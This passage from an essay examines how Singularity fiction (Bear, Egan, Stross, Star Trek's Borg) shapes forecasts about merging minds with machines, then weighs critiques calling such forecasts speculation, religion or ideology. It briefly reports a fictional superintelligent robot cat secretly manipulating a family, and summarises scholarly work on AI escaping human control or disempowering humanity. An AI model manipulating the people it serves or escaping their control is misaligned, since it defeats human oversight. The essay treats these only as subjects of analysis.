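Greg Bear published "Blood Music" as a story in 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. A biotechnologist, Vergil Ulam, turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. The cells multiply, rewrite their own genes and become intelligent. They improve his eyesight, posture, strength and mind, then begin to rebuild him and spread to other people. In the novel, they absorb most living things in North America and finally leave for an existence in which thought needs no physical medium.

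In Bear's story, superhuman intelligence arises by the biological route, and almost nobody chooses to merge with it. The cells first make changes that most patients would welcome, and they are already in control by the time anyone has a reason to refuse. This is more worrying than a machine that attacks, because the early stages would look like successful medicine.

Bear's timetable is harder to accept. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) uses the story as its example of a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious warning signs. Fifty doublings would turn one gram of cells into about a billion tonnes. At eight hours per doubling, that would take nearly 17 days, even with unlimited food and no problem getting rid of the heat. A network of existing computers could be taken over much faster because it wouldn't have to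 grow first.

### Egan's narrators

The narrator of Egan's *Learning to Be Me* (1995; first published in *Interzone* in 1990) learns at six that a small jewel in his skull is "learning to be me". The jewel receives the same sights, sounds and chemical signals as his brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Engineers train one neural network to imitate another in much the same way. Most people switch to the jewel, which can last a billion years, in their twenties. A surgeon gives it control of the body and then removes the brain.

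The narrator agrees to switch the same day as his wife, Daphne, but runs away. She goes through with it, divorces him and writes to tell him how easy it was. Her letter can't reassure him, because the teacher has trained her jewel to say whatever her brain would have said. He eventually books the operation, but two months before it his teacher breaks down and his body starts doing things he has not chosen. He realises that he is the jewel and that the brain has been in control all along. He lets the surgeon destroy the brain, and looks forward to immortality.

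In many stories about uploading, a character falls asleep in a body and wakes up in a machine. The same "I" goes on talking, so readers accept that the same person has survived, though the pronoun is their only evidence. Egan makes the pronoun ambiguous. Until the teacher fails, two minds are thinking the same thoughts, and either could be the narrator. The jewel can truthfully say that it remembers an unbroken life, yet a brain that also thought of itself as this man is dead. Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* (2025) calls the story "wholly personal", and the ambiguity depends on that, because an all-knowing narrator would have had to tell us from the beginning which mind was speaking. The story shows that a continuous narrator cannot settle whether the man survived, which is a question for philosophy.

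In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) uses a cut between scenes to get past a harder problem. The novel's "Copies" are software emulations of people. In one experiment, a computer calculates the moments of a Copy's experience in reverse order, and the Copy, Paul Durham, still feels time running forwards. He concludes that the order of the calculation doesn't matter, and then that the computer doesn't either. According to this idea, which the novel calls the Dust Theory, events scattered through the universe would be enough for a mind if they happened to form the right pattern.

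The experiment is weaker evidence than Durham thinks. To calculate the last moment first, including the Copy's memories of the moments before it, the computer would probably have to calculate those earlier moments in the normal order, and the Copy might have had the experience during that calculation.

Durham acts on the theory anyway. He starts a simulated universe, Elysium, as a permanent home for Copies, and the computers on Earth run only its beginning. Its starting pattern is a "Garden of Eden" configuration, one that no earlier state of that universe could have produced. Egan then moves the story inside Elysium, thousands of years later by its own clock, where the characters are still alive. Readers accept that the pattern went on without a machine because the next chapter takes place there, although nobody has explained how it could.

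Egan argues against the pure form of the theory in an FAQ about *Permutation City* on his website. He reasons that if every pattern containing an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in an orderly world by billions to one. He considers the fact that our world is very orderly strong evidence that the theory is false. Yet he wrote a good novel in which it is true, so a serious author's plot is not necessarily a forecast.

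Changing the narrator can make the same technology look quite different. Ken Liu's "Staying Behind" follows a man who refuses to be uploaded. According to a review in Strange Horizons, he fears that an uploaded person is "a mere algorithm", and his community slides back down "the technology curve" because too few people with bodies are left to keep its technology running. We never learn from an uploaded person's point of view whether he is right, and his fear is no better evidence than the contentment of Egan's jewel. But his town would decline whichever of them was right, and advocates of voluntary merging rarely discuss that problem.

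### *Accelerando* and the single line of events

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through a Singularity that takes most of a century. Manfred Macx wears glasses connected to software that holds much of his memory, and when a thief takes them he hardly knows who he is. His case is an extreme version of Otto and the notebook. Copies of his daughter Amber travel to another star in a spacecraft the size of a drinks can. Minds descended from human software take the inner planets apart to build computers and run an economy that unenhanced people cannot understand. The remaining humans move to Saturn and later have to flee. Stross also uses Vinge's device of the superhuman in disguise: the family's robot cat turns out to be a superintelligence that has been manipulating them for years.

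Vinge classed the book as a "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts for years and whose beginning and end may be debatable. He thought Stross was attempting something nearly impossible, a fun story about "characters who are slipping beyond human ken". Stross manages it by following the characters who remain easiest for humans to understand.

*Accelerando* is also an unusually clear case of fiction changing someone's beliefs. In *The Technological Singularity as Story*, Last (2026) interviewed the futurist Nikola Danaylov, who read the novel in about 2006, around the same time as Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's graphs impressed him intellectually, but he said a graph becomes real only when a story gives it characters that readers care about. He decided to devote his life to the subject.

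Danaylov called the two works "basically the same exact book", one fiction and the other non-fiction. Both describe a trend of accelerating computation, but they disagree about what happens to people. Kurzweil expects enhanced minds to look after those who stay as they are, while in Stross's story enhanced minds drive them out of the inner solar system. The trend is equally consistent with both outcomes, so a reader convinced of it by the characters would gain no reason to expect either one.

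A novel normally has one line of events, which makes the events seem to follow from one another more tightly than they would in life. Stross could have had the planets survive, or the economy stay within human understanding, but a reader sees only the version he wrote. Non-fiction can have the same fault. Danaylov's biggest objection to Kurzweil is that the six epochs form a single storyline with one destination.

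### The Borg

The best-known forced merger on screen is by the Borg, whom *Star Trek: The Next Generation* introduced in 1989. The Borg are beings of many species, full of implants and linked into one collective mind, who capture other people and add them to it. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), they capture the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, take his knowledge and use him as their spokesman. His crew rescue him and send a command through his link that puts the Borg ship to sleep. Doctors then remove the implants, and he recovers, though he is ashamed of how the Borg used him.

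Altman hoped that merged people and machines would be a single team. The Borg are one, but they avoid conflict only because no member has a separate will. The episode also illustrates the danger of hacking that Urban raised. The Borg learn their enemy's plans from one captured mind, and the enemy then uses that mind to hack the Borg.

Picard's recovery implies that a merged person is still there underneath and can be rescued. But the same actor plays him throughout, and a weekly series needed its captain back, neither of which suggests that a real merger would be reversible. The Borg may also have taught viewers to watch for the wrong danger. Anyone would resist the Borg, who arrive by force with pale skin and visible tubes, but people welcome Bear's cells and Altman's addictive phones.

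### Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The works came from the English-speaking West, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Immortality is the hope of using AI to live much longer, and its matching fear is inhumanity, losing one's identity by becoming more machine than human. Ease is the hope of freedom from work, and the fear is obsolescence. Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy one's desires, and the fear is alienation from other people. Dominance is the hope of power over others, and the fear is an uprising by the machines that provide it. Cave and Dihal argue that the hopes are unstable because the conditions that would fulfil each one also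 make its matching fear possible.

Merger belongs mainly to the first pair. The implant or upload that keeps someone alive might also replace them, and Egan's jewel does both in the same operation. The defensive merger that Musk recommends is harder to place, because people would be accepting a risk of inhumanity in order to avoid an uprising.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, presented the eight ideas as short statements to a representative sample of 1,078 members of the British public, 85% of whom had heard of AI. The table shows the share who recognised each idea from the media or conversation.

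| Hope | Recognised | Matching fear | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | Inhumanity | 13% |
| Ease | 53% | Obsolescence | 55% |
| Gratification | 16% | Alienation | 20% |
| Dominance | 30% | Uprising | 44% |

The statement closest to merger, that AI might enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human, was the least familiar of the eight. It was also among the least popular, with 38% concerned and 8% excited, and only 12% thought it likely. Immortality excited slightly more people than it worried, but that statement mentioned medicine and drugs, not implants or uploading. The survey therefore presented changing the body with machines only as a fear, so it can't show how people would react to the same change as a way to stay alive.

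It also gives little evidence that fiction causes such attitudes. When people explained AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and every title they named was a film or television series. Cave and colleagues considered this number too small to support a conclusion. People may also absorb ideas from films without naming them.

### Whether fiction misleads forecasters or helps them

Fiction can be used where it doesn't belong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal points out that a 100-page US Navy report cited Asimov's laws of robotics, which she calls "a storytelling device". Asimov got his plots from the ways the laws go wrong, so they are a poor model for a safety rule.

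Vivid detail is a subtler problem. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \leq P(A).$$

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too.

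A Singularity novel contains many such additions. Suppose that human-level AI arrives, engineers connect it to the brain, the link greatly improves people's thinking, and the enhanced minds are kind to everyone else. If each event has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24%. A fifth event with the same odds lowers that to 17%, though a good novelist would use it to make the story more convincing.

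Readers can also make the opposite error, finding each Singularity novel far-fetched and concluding that nothing of the kind will happen. If five incompatible plots each had a 5% chance, there would be a 25% chance that one of them came true. The improbability of *Blood Music* is therefore hardly an argument against superintelligence arriving some other way.

Detail can be useful when it supplies a mechanism that nobody had considered. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters may have been unable to think of a reason for the superpowers to suspend relations until they read about an invasion of Poland. They could then reasonably have raised their estimate of a suspension, as long as it stayed above their estimate for the invasion and suspension together. Daphne's letter is useful in the same way, because it shows that cheerful reports from uploaded people would prove very little, however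 unlikely the jewel may be. Cave (2020), in *AI*, also values science fiction as a place to criticise technologists' promises about uploading.

Vinge wanted to use stories for planning. In the April 2005 talk he warned his audience not to accept a trend extrapolation or "a single grand projection", and to work out several credible scenarios instead. Planners would then watch for early symptoms of each one, and might take advantage of it or prevent it. He admitted that this would not cover every surprise. In September he listed possible paths to the Singularity and matched them with things to read. These were some of the stories:

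| Path | Stories |
|---|---|
| AI research succeeds | Hannes Alfvén, *The End of Man?* |
| The Internet becomes alive and intelligent | Bruce Sterling, "Maneki Neko" |
| Networks of tiny devices spread through the physical world | Karl Schroeder, *Ventus* |
| Brain-computer links amplify people | Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die"; Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" |
| Biology amplifies people | Vinge, "Win a Nobel Prize!" |

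Reading across such a list is a good way to avoid fixing on a single plot line, because each story shows what the others leave out. It doesn't establish how likely any path is, and the number of stories about a future is a bad guide to its likelihood. The April talk covered four scenarios, and Vinge could name plenty of fiction for only one of them, the Singularity. He had two books for a world where computers stop working, and only his own *A Deepness in the Sky* for one where hardware stops improving and people live with old software forever. The fourth scenario was a world of inescapable automated policing. He found nothing mysterious about how it might come about, but he knew of no clear-cut story about it and asked the audience for examples.

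## The objection that these scenarios are speculation

Vinge's planners could use a story without believing it, but people who forecast a Singularity or recommend a merger want others to believe them. Critics often reply that these claims are speculation. They may mean that the idea of a Singularity is unclear, that there is little evidence for it, or that talk of remote possibilities leads people to make bad choices now. These complaints need separate answers, because a clear idea may have no evidence behind it, and a well-supported forecast may still be a poor use of a government's time.

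### Whether the idea is clear

In a philosophical argument from 2023, the complaint about clarity takes the form of a trilemma, a choice among three unwelcome options. It is aimed at anyone who believes that a technological singularity is likely soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. According to this argument, "singularity" in those claims is either literal, metaphorical or meaningless.

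If "singularity" is meant literally, some quantity has to become infinite. In the simplest formula for water circling a drain, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so its speed at the centre would be infinite. The formula leaves something out, and real water never reaches infinite speed. A literal technological singularity would likewise exist only in the equations.

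If "Singularity" is a metaphor for a huge change in civilisation, believers have to show that the change is coming. Their usual evidence is that technology has been accelerating, but the same data fit an S-curve, as Modis argued against Kurzweil. If the word means nothing, claims that contain it are meaningless too, and no observation could count against them. On this argument, people should drop the concept, although machines with superhuman intelligence may still arrive.

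The intelligence-explosion sense largely escapes this trilemma. Thorstad rejects the idea because of its growth assumptions but clearly states it as the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. That claim doesn't involve anything infinite. Under the trilemma, any such almost-literal account is an attempt to have it both ways, but a bomb literally explodes even though it releases a finite amount of energy.

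The S-curve is also less of a problem for this sense, because the forecast relies on a mechanism, AI systems improving AI systems, and not only on extending a chart. The gains may shrink from one generation to the next, which would make the forecast wrong, but researchers could discover that by measuring them. The idea is also meaningful enough that *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* can separate a stronger version from a weaker one. The paper rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety.

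"Quickly" and "intelligent" are still vague, so a forecaster has to choose thresholds. Large changes often have this problem. Historians can say a good deal about the Industrial Revolution even though nobody can name the day it began.

Other uses of "singularity" are more vulnerable to this objection. Hanson has used the word for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the rise of farming and of industry. According to the trilemma, plain words would be better here, which is good advice. The strong event-horizon view comes closest to being untestable, because anything that happens is compatible with a future that nobody can predict at all.

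### Whether there is enough evidence

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how scholars argue that AI might escape human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers in English on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They found 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, checking the abstracts left 110, and reading the papers left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, noting how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

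Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness or sentience, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Many also gave dates or probabilities. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another claimed that language agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective. They also found that almost no paper discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. They conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries" and that policymakers need not give them priority.

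The failure to address material conditions is the most serious fault, since an AI that improves itself still needs hardware. But the review mostly uses phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell exactly how common each fault is. It also leaves out everything since September 2024, and the books, blogs and other publications where much of this debate takes place. Even where the review shows that the arguments for a conclusion are weak, the conclusion may still be true.

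The review is only partly about the Singularity. Its search terms covered existential and catastrophic risk, human extinction, and rogue or uncontrollable AI. People could cause a catastrophe with AI that never improves itself, and the Singularity Kurzweil hopes for would not be a catastrophe. The two subjects overlap in papers that predict a sudden intelligence explosion, and these need to explain where the chips and electricity would come from. The criticism about consciousness does not affect Chalmers's argument, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The review also provides little evidence about brain implants, which the reviewers were not looking for.

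In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) argues that nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to measure how far AI has come. He adds that a Singularity would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases against which to check their predictions. He concludes from these limits that most speculation about AI has no legitimate place in policymaking. Much of his essay concerns the politics, business interests and conduct of the people who speculate, which may be good reasons to check their claims carefully but cannot show that the claims are false.

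People can sometimes predict an event that has never happened. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before December 1942, but physicists had good reason to expect one because they had measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The corresponding figure for an intelligence explosion would be how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. As long as we lack a good measurement of it, Grba's objection is a strong one against confident forecasts and equally against confident denials.

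The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to find out how far apart reasonable people could be. He divided Vinge's scenario into three steps, each of which requires the one before:

$$P(C) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \times P(C \text{ given } B).$$

He then chose the lowest and highest probabilities that he thought anyone could defend without claiming to know more than experts did.

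| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level AI within 100 years | 10% | 90% |
| B: it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent | 10% | 90% |
| C: the world changes beyond recognition | 20% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | 73% |

Nielsen thought even 0.2% was high enough to take seriously, but the result depends on how he divided the scenario into steps. A reader pointed out that splitting step C in two and giving each half a range of 20% to 90% would change the range for that step to 4% to 81%. The lowest overall figure would then fall to 0.04% without any new evidence about AI. Nielsen answered that splitting a step cannot change its probability. He was right, but the halves then need higher probabilities than the whole step, and a rule of thumb about uncertainty cannot determine them.

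The method is more useful for showing where people disagree. Step A looks much more likely now than when Nielsen wrote, before the current AI systems existed, so most of the dispute is about step B.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected instead to a faulty form of argument that he saw in many discussions of the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. In his view, they began with something that might happen, then treated it as if it would, and concluded that its consequences demanded attention now.

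One of his examples is a cure for ageing. If people ever found one, they would have to ask whether withholding it amounted to murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

The same thing can happen in an argument about brain implants:

1. Engineers might build an implant that greatly improves people's thinking.
2. If they do, people without one will be unable to compete.
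3. Parents, schools and governments must therefore prepare now for a world divided between the enhanced and the rest.

The second step may well be true. But the third follows only if the implant is likely enough to arrive in time for the preparations to matter, and the argument moves from "might" to "will" without showing that it is. This can affect real decisions. Wang's plan to delay having children until an implant can augment them makes sense only if the implant comes fairly soon, since someone who waited forty years for it might never have children.

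Nordmann found that trend lines often lead people to drop the "if" from claims about future technology. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which reported that patients could send 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, per minute a few years later. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020.

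Two measurements cannot support that forecast. If the speed kept rising by the same amount each year as it did on average from 2002 to 2006, patients in 2020 would send about 22 letters a minute. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would send about 179,000. The speed of ordinary speech falls within that range, but so do many other speeds.

Nordmann also thought the forecast confused two kinds of device. The patients used one that let them spell out words by concentrating hard. To build one that sends thoughts directly, engineers would need to know how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and they would not learn that by making spelling faster. An implant could therefore reach the speed of speech without bringing anyone much closer to the shared thinking that Kurzweil and Musk have in mind.

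A later article, *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), suggested why scientists don't challenge such forecasts more often. Experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own fields, but large projects bring together people from many fields, who have to take one another's word. An engineer may trust a physiologist about the brain while the physiologist trusts the engineer about the chip. Nordmann gave no data on how often this happens, but merging minds with machines would need this kind of project.

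His main worry was that moral attention is scarce. While ethicists debated mind-reading machines, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain can relieve tremors and severe depression. The technique also affects mood, which raises questions about patients' control over themselves. Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, similarly complains that talk of the Singularity distracts ethicists from the harms of existing systems, such as algorithmic bias.

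Nanotechnology is an example of the problem. *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, recounts that early debate centred on "grey goo", Drexler's scenario of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the world. The image has continued to dominate public ideas of the field, and Drexler later wished he had never coined the term. Specialists now pay more attention to whether nanomaterials are toxic. This single case shows that distraction is possible, but not how common it is.

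Nordmann did not object to using imaginary cases to examine ideas. Imagining a brain gradually replaced by a device can help philosophers think about personal identity even if no engineer ever builds one, because the exercise doesn't require anyone to believe that it is coming.

### In defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that some speculative possibilities could bring great harm or great good, and that people have to evaluate them in advance to know which to avoid and which to pursue. She argued that if ethicists waited until a technology was about to arrive, scientists would already have chosen its direction without them. She considered how speculative a subject is less important than what is most valuable and how to get more of it.

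She pointed out that people often act on small chances. If a child is trapped in a cave and has probably died, most of us would still want a rescue team to go in. King and colleagues reply that if several children were trapped in different caves and there were too few rescuers, the team should start where it had the best chance of saving a child. They accept that an unlikely but very valuable outcome can create moral obligations, but think these must be weighed against others, and that current or imminent problems should normally come first.

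The comparison with the caves is a good argument for preferring work that is likely to succeed, but a weaker one for preferring current problems, because a distant problem can be almost certain to arise and a current one can be impossible to solve.

A small chance of a very large loss can justify a large expense, so people can support spending on prevention without believing that the loss will probably happen. Suppose a safety programme costs £1 billion and is meant to prevent a loss of £1 trillion. On average it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who put the chance at 30% could easily think the programme worthwhile, while someone who put it at 0.2% would need the programme to cut that chance by more than half.

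This reasoning has a limit, because a nonzero chance of disaster is not enough to forbid an activity. If it were, chemists could never make a new compound, since nobody can be certain that it wouldn't start a reaction that destroyed the ozone layer.

Early preparation can also be useful when the forecast is wrong. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, described how doctors might use genetic tests to choose preventive drugs for a healthy young patient in 2010. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. But the project had set aside 5% of its budget for work on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues judge that this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. For example, the question of who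 must maintain an implant after its maker closes is easier to settle before thousands of people have one.

Defenders of speculation can also point out that predicting a future much like the present is speculative. A government that plans pensions for 2060 must make assumptions about how long people will live and whether they will have jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". Nordmann quoted this as an example of bad reasoning, because being unable to rule something out does not make it likely.

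Nordmann was right about the logic, but AI's progress since then makes Bostrom's warning look like the better judgement. Scientists have also been too quick to call things impossible. According to King and colleagues, two leading researchers reported in 1984 that mammals could not be cloned by the method they had tried, and Dolly the sheep was born twelve years later. Collins's forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, so neither enthusiasm nor doubt is a safe default.

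### Disciplined and idle speculation

Since people cannot avoid speculating about the future, they need ways to tell when it is worth doing. The debate suggests several tests:

- The claim could turn out to be false. "Machines will one day transcend us" is too vague. A forecast that each round of AI-led research will bring gains at least as large as the last is specific enough to fail.
- Each step has its own evidence. Cheaper computing helps to show that engineers can afford a large artificial mind, but it does not show that they can connect one to a brain.
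- The author separates what the laws of nature allow from what engineers know how to build. A nanobot may be physically possible even if nobody knows how to power it inside a capillary.
- The forecast includes the material and social conditions it depends on. Bareis and colleagues suggest asking about infrastructure, ownership and regulation. For a merger, these would include surgeons, clinical trials and a company that stays in business.
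- Readers can see who benefits. Bareis and colleagues also ask whether authors have a financial or political interest in the attention. Such an interest does not refute a forecast, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

The advice should also be no firmer than the forecast behind it. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School argues that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theoretical questions. Grunwald accepts speculation as a kind of exploratory philosophy, as long as writers make clear what sort of knowledge they are claiming and do not present the result as applied ethics. For example, a philosopher can assume a perfect implant to ask whether a person would survive using it, but a health minister should not set a budget on that assumption.

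These rules are a little too strict for dangers that leave no time to prepare once they are certain. It then helps to ask how much harm a mistake would do. A government needs only modest evidence to start measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research, because the work is cheap and can be stopped at any time. A healthy person needs far stronger evidence before letting a surgeon replace part of their brain, because nobody could put the original part back.

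## The objection that the Singularity is a religion or an ideology

Some critics are more interested in why people want to believe in the Singularity than in whether it will happen. They argue that it promises immortality and a better world to people who no longer expect these from God, or that it makes the wealth and power of technology companies look like a service to humanity. Several critics hold both views, which are compatible.

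### Noble's religion of technology

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors had pursued religious aims for about a thousand years. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, he says he means his claim "literally and historically", not only that enthusiasm for technology resembles religious feeling. In his account, technology and Christianity developed together, and religious belief still runs through technical work.

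Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a review of Noble's book, explains where he thinks this began. Early Christians regarded the practical arts as a distraction from spiritual life or a comfort for fallen humanity. In the Middle Ages, some monks and theologians came to see them as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Noble follows this hope through Francis Bacon and Newton to the space programme and AI. His chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", describes researchers who saw disembodied intelligence as a step towards living forever.

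Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspected that Noble had the order of events backwards. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* points out that medieval Europeans already had the horse collar, more windmills and better glass before the prophet Joachim of Fiore, whom Barnes took to be Noble's first major example. Barnes thought people wanted these inventions for ordinary reasons and then defended them in Christian terms because their culture was Christian. The dates don't settle the matter, since Noble also cites John Scotus Erigena, who wrote three centuries before Joachim. Barnes also complained that Noble quotes religious scientists and engineers without showing what proportion of their colleagues agreed. The quotations prove that some people had religious motives, but not that the technology would have failed to appear without those motives.

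Noble thought the story served a technical priesthood and its patrons, who wanted profits and weapons. He argued that technology so often fails to meet basic needs because its visionaries wanted to rise above such needs. He added that they never meant their salvation to be for everyone, and Torres says much the same about merging with AI.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Geraci (2010) makes a narrower claim about popular science books, chiefly those of Moravec and Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation, in which God will soon defeat evil and remake the world. The modern authors mostly reject that God, but Geraci finds the same pattern in their books, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI".

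| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What divides the world | Good and evil | Mind and body |
| What is wrong now | Good people suffer | Minds learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will replace it | God's kingdom | A universe of computation |
| How people will enter | In glorified, angelic bodies | As uploaded minds |
| Why it must happen | God's plan | Evolution |

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both versions can have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction. In the AI books, technology creates an earthly paradise before machine life replaces biological life.

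Some of these parallels are closer than others. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future minds to bring back the dead as detailed simulations, which a forecast about computers hardly needed to include. Unhappiness about forgetting and dying, however, is too common to point to any particular religion. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, by contrast, respond to a national disaster, the Roman destruction of the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. The pattern also fits uploading much better than brain implants. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, another author in the group, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Licklider's partnership between people and computers hardly fits at all, since it offered neither paradise nor immortality.

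Geraci also has some direct evidence. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote in a 2005 book about the need for a new religion. But in the same book he said that being a Singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith.

Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow natural and manufactured objects to be sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories introduced robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci concludes that people can give robots a religious meaning without expecting to escape into them. The comparison suggests that culture affects what people hope for from machines. A handful of examples isn't enough to establish how strong the effect is, however, and Geraci asks for much more data.

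By 2010 these ideas had reached people with money and influence. Kurzweil had spoken to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and had founded Singularity University on a NASA site with funding from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci says advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research, but he doesn't separate Kurzweil's effect from that of the scientists and companies who also wanted the money.

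Critics often shorten the religious comparison to "the rapture of the nerds". In the Rapture, as many evangelical Christians understand it, Christ will lift believers from the Earth before or during a time of disaster. The SF Encyclopedia quotes "the Rapture for nerds" from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). A participant in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, also traced the joke to MacLeod, though someone may have made it earlier. In MacLeod's novel, the superhuman minds exist and live on Jupiter, so the character is mocking people's hopes for the event, not denying that it could happen.

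### Fedorov and Teilhard

To show that one idea came from another, a historian needs a meeting, a citation or a borrowed name, not just a resemblance. Two religious thinkers who often appear in histories of the Singularity have some such connections to it, along with many looser resemblances.

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Scientists would learn to control nature, gather the scattered particles of the dead and rebuild their bodies, so that each generation could restore its parents. The Earth would be too small for them all, so people would have to settle other planets. Fedorov thought God wanted people to do this work themselves.

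In the 1870s Fedorov guided the reading of a poor student in his library, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later helped found the theory of spaceflight. Historians disagree about how much of Fedorov's philosophy Tsiolkovsky adopted. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel named *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) after Russian cosmism, the movement Fedorov inspired. Kurzweil's hope of recreating his dead father as an AI closely resembles Fedorov's programme, but there is no good evidence that he took the idea from Fedorov, and he could have come to it simply because he misses his father.

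The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) thought evolution was heading for an "Omega Point", where human minds would unite with one another and with God. He expected a layer of shared thought to spread around the Earth before then, and in a 1947 essay he gave the new electronic computers a part in it. His friend the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In 1994 the physicist Frank Tipler openly used Teilhard's term for his own theory, in which computation near the end of the universe brings back the dead as simulations.

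Kurzweil's final epoch, in which the universe wakes up, resembles Teilhard's Omega Point. But Teilhard believed that Omega already existed and was drawing evolution towards itself, and his scheme depends on this. Kurzweil instead extends a trend in computing, and his charts would be the same if Omega did not exist.

### The TESCREAL argument

Geraci and Robinson introduce an essay by Syed Mustafa Ali, who criticises Geraci for overlooking race and colonialism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make similar concerns central to their own account. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, and explained it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

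- Transhumanism aims to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects the Singularity to help bring about a far better future.
- Cosmism, in Goertzel's modern version, looks forward to merging with technology and spreading through space.
- Rationalism is a community, centred on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, that tries to improve people's reasoning.
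- Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these movements help drive the race to build AGI and grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, adds that racism, classism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's evidence: the movements have overlapping members, descend from transhumanism, expect either utopia or apocalypse, care a great deal about IQ, and have received tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires.

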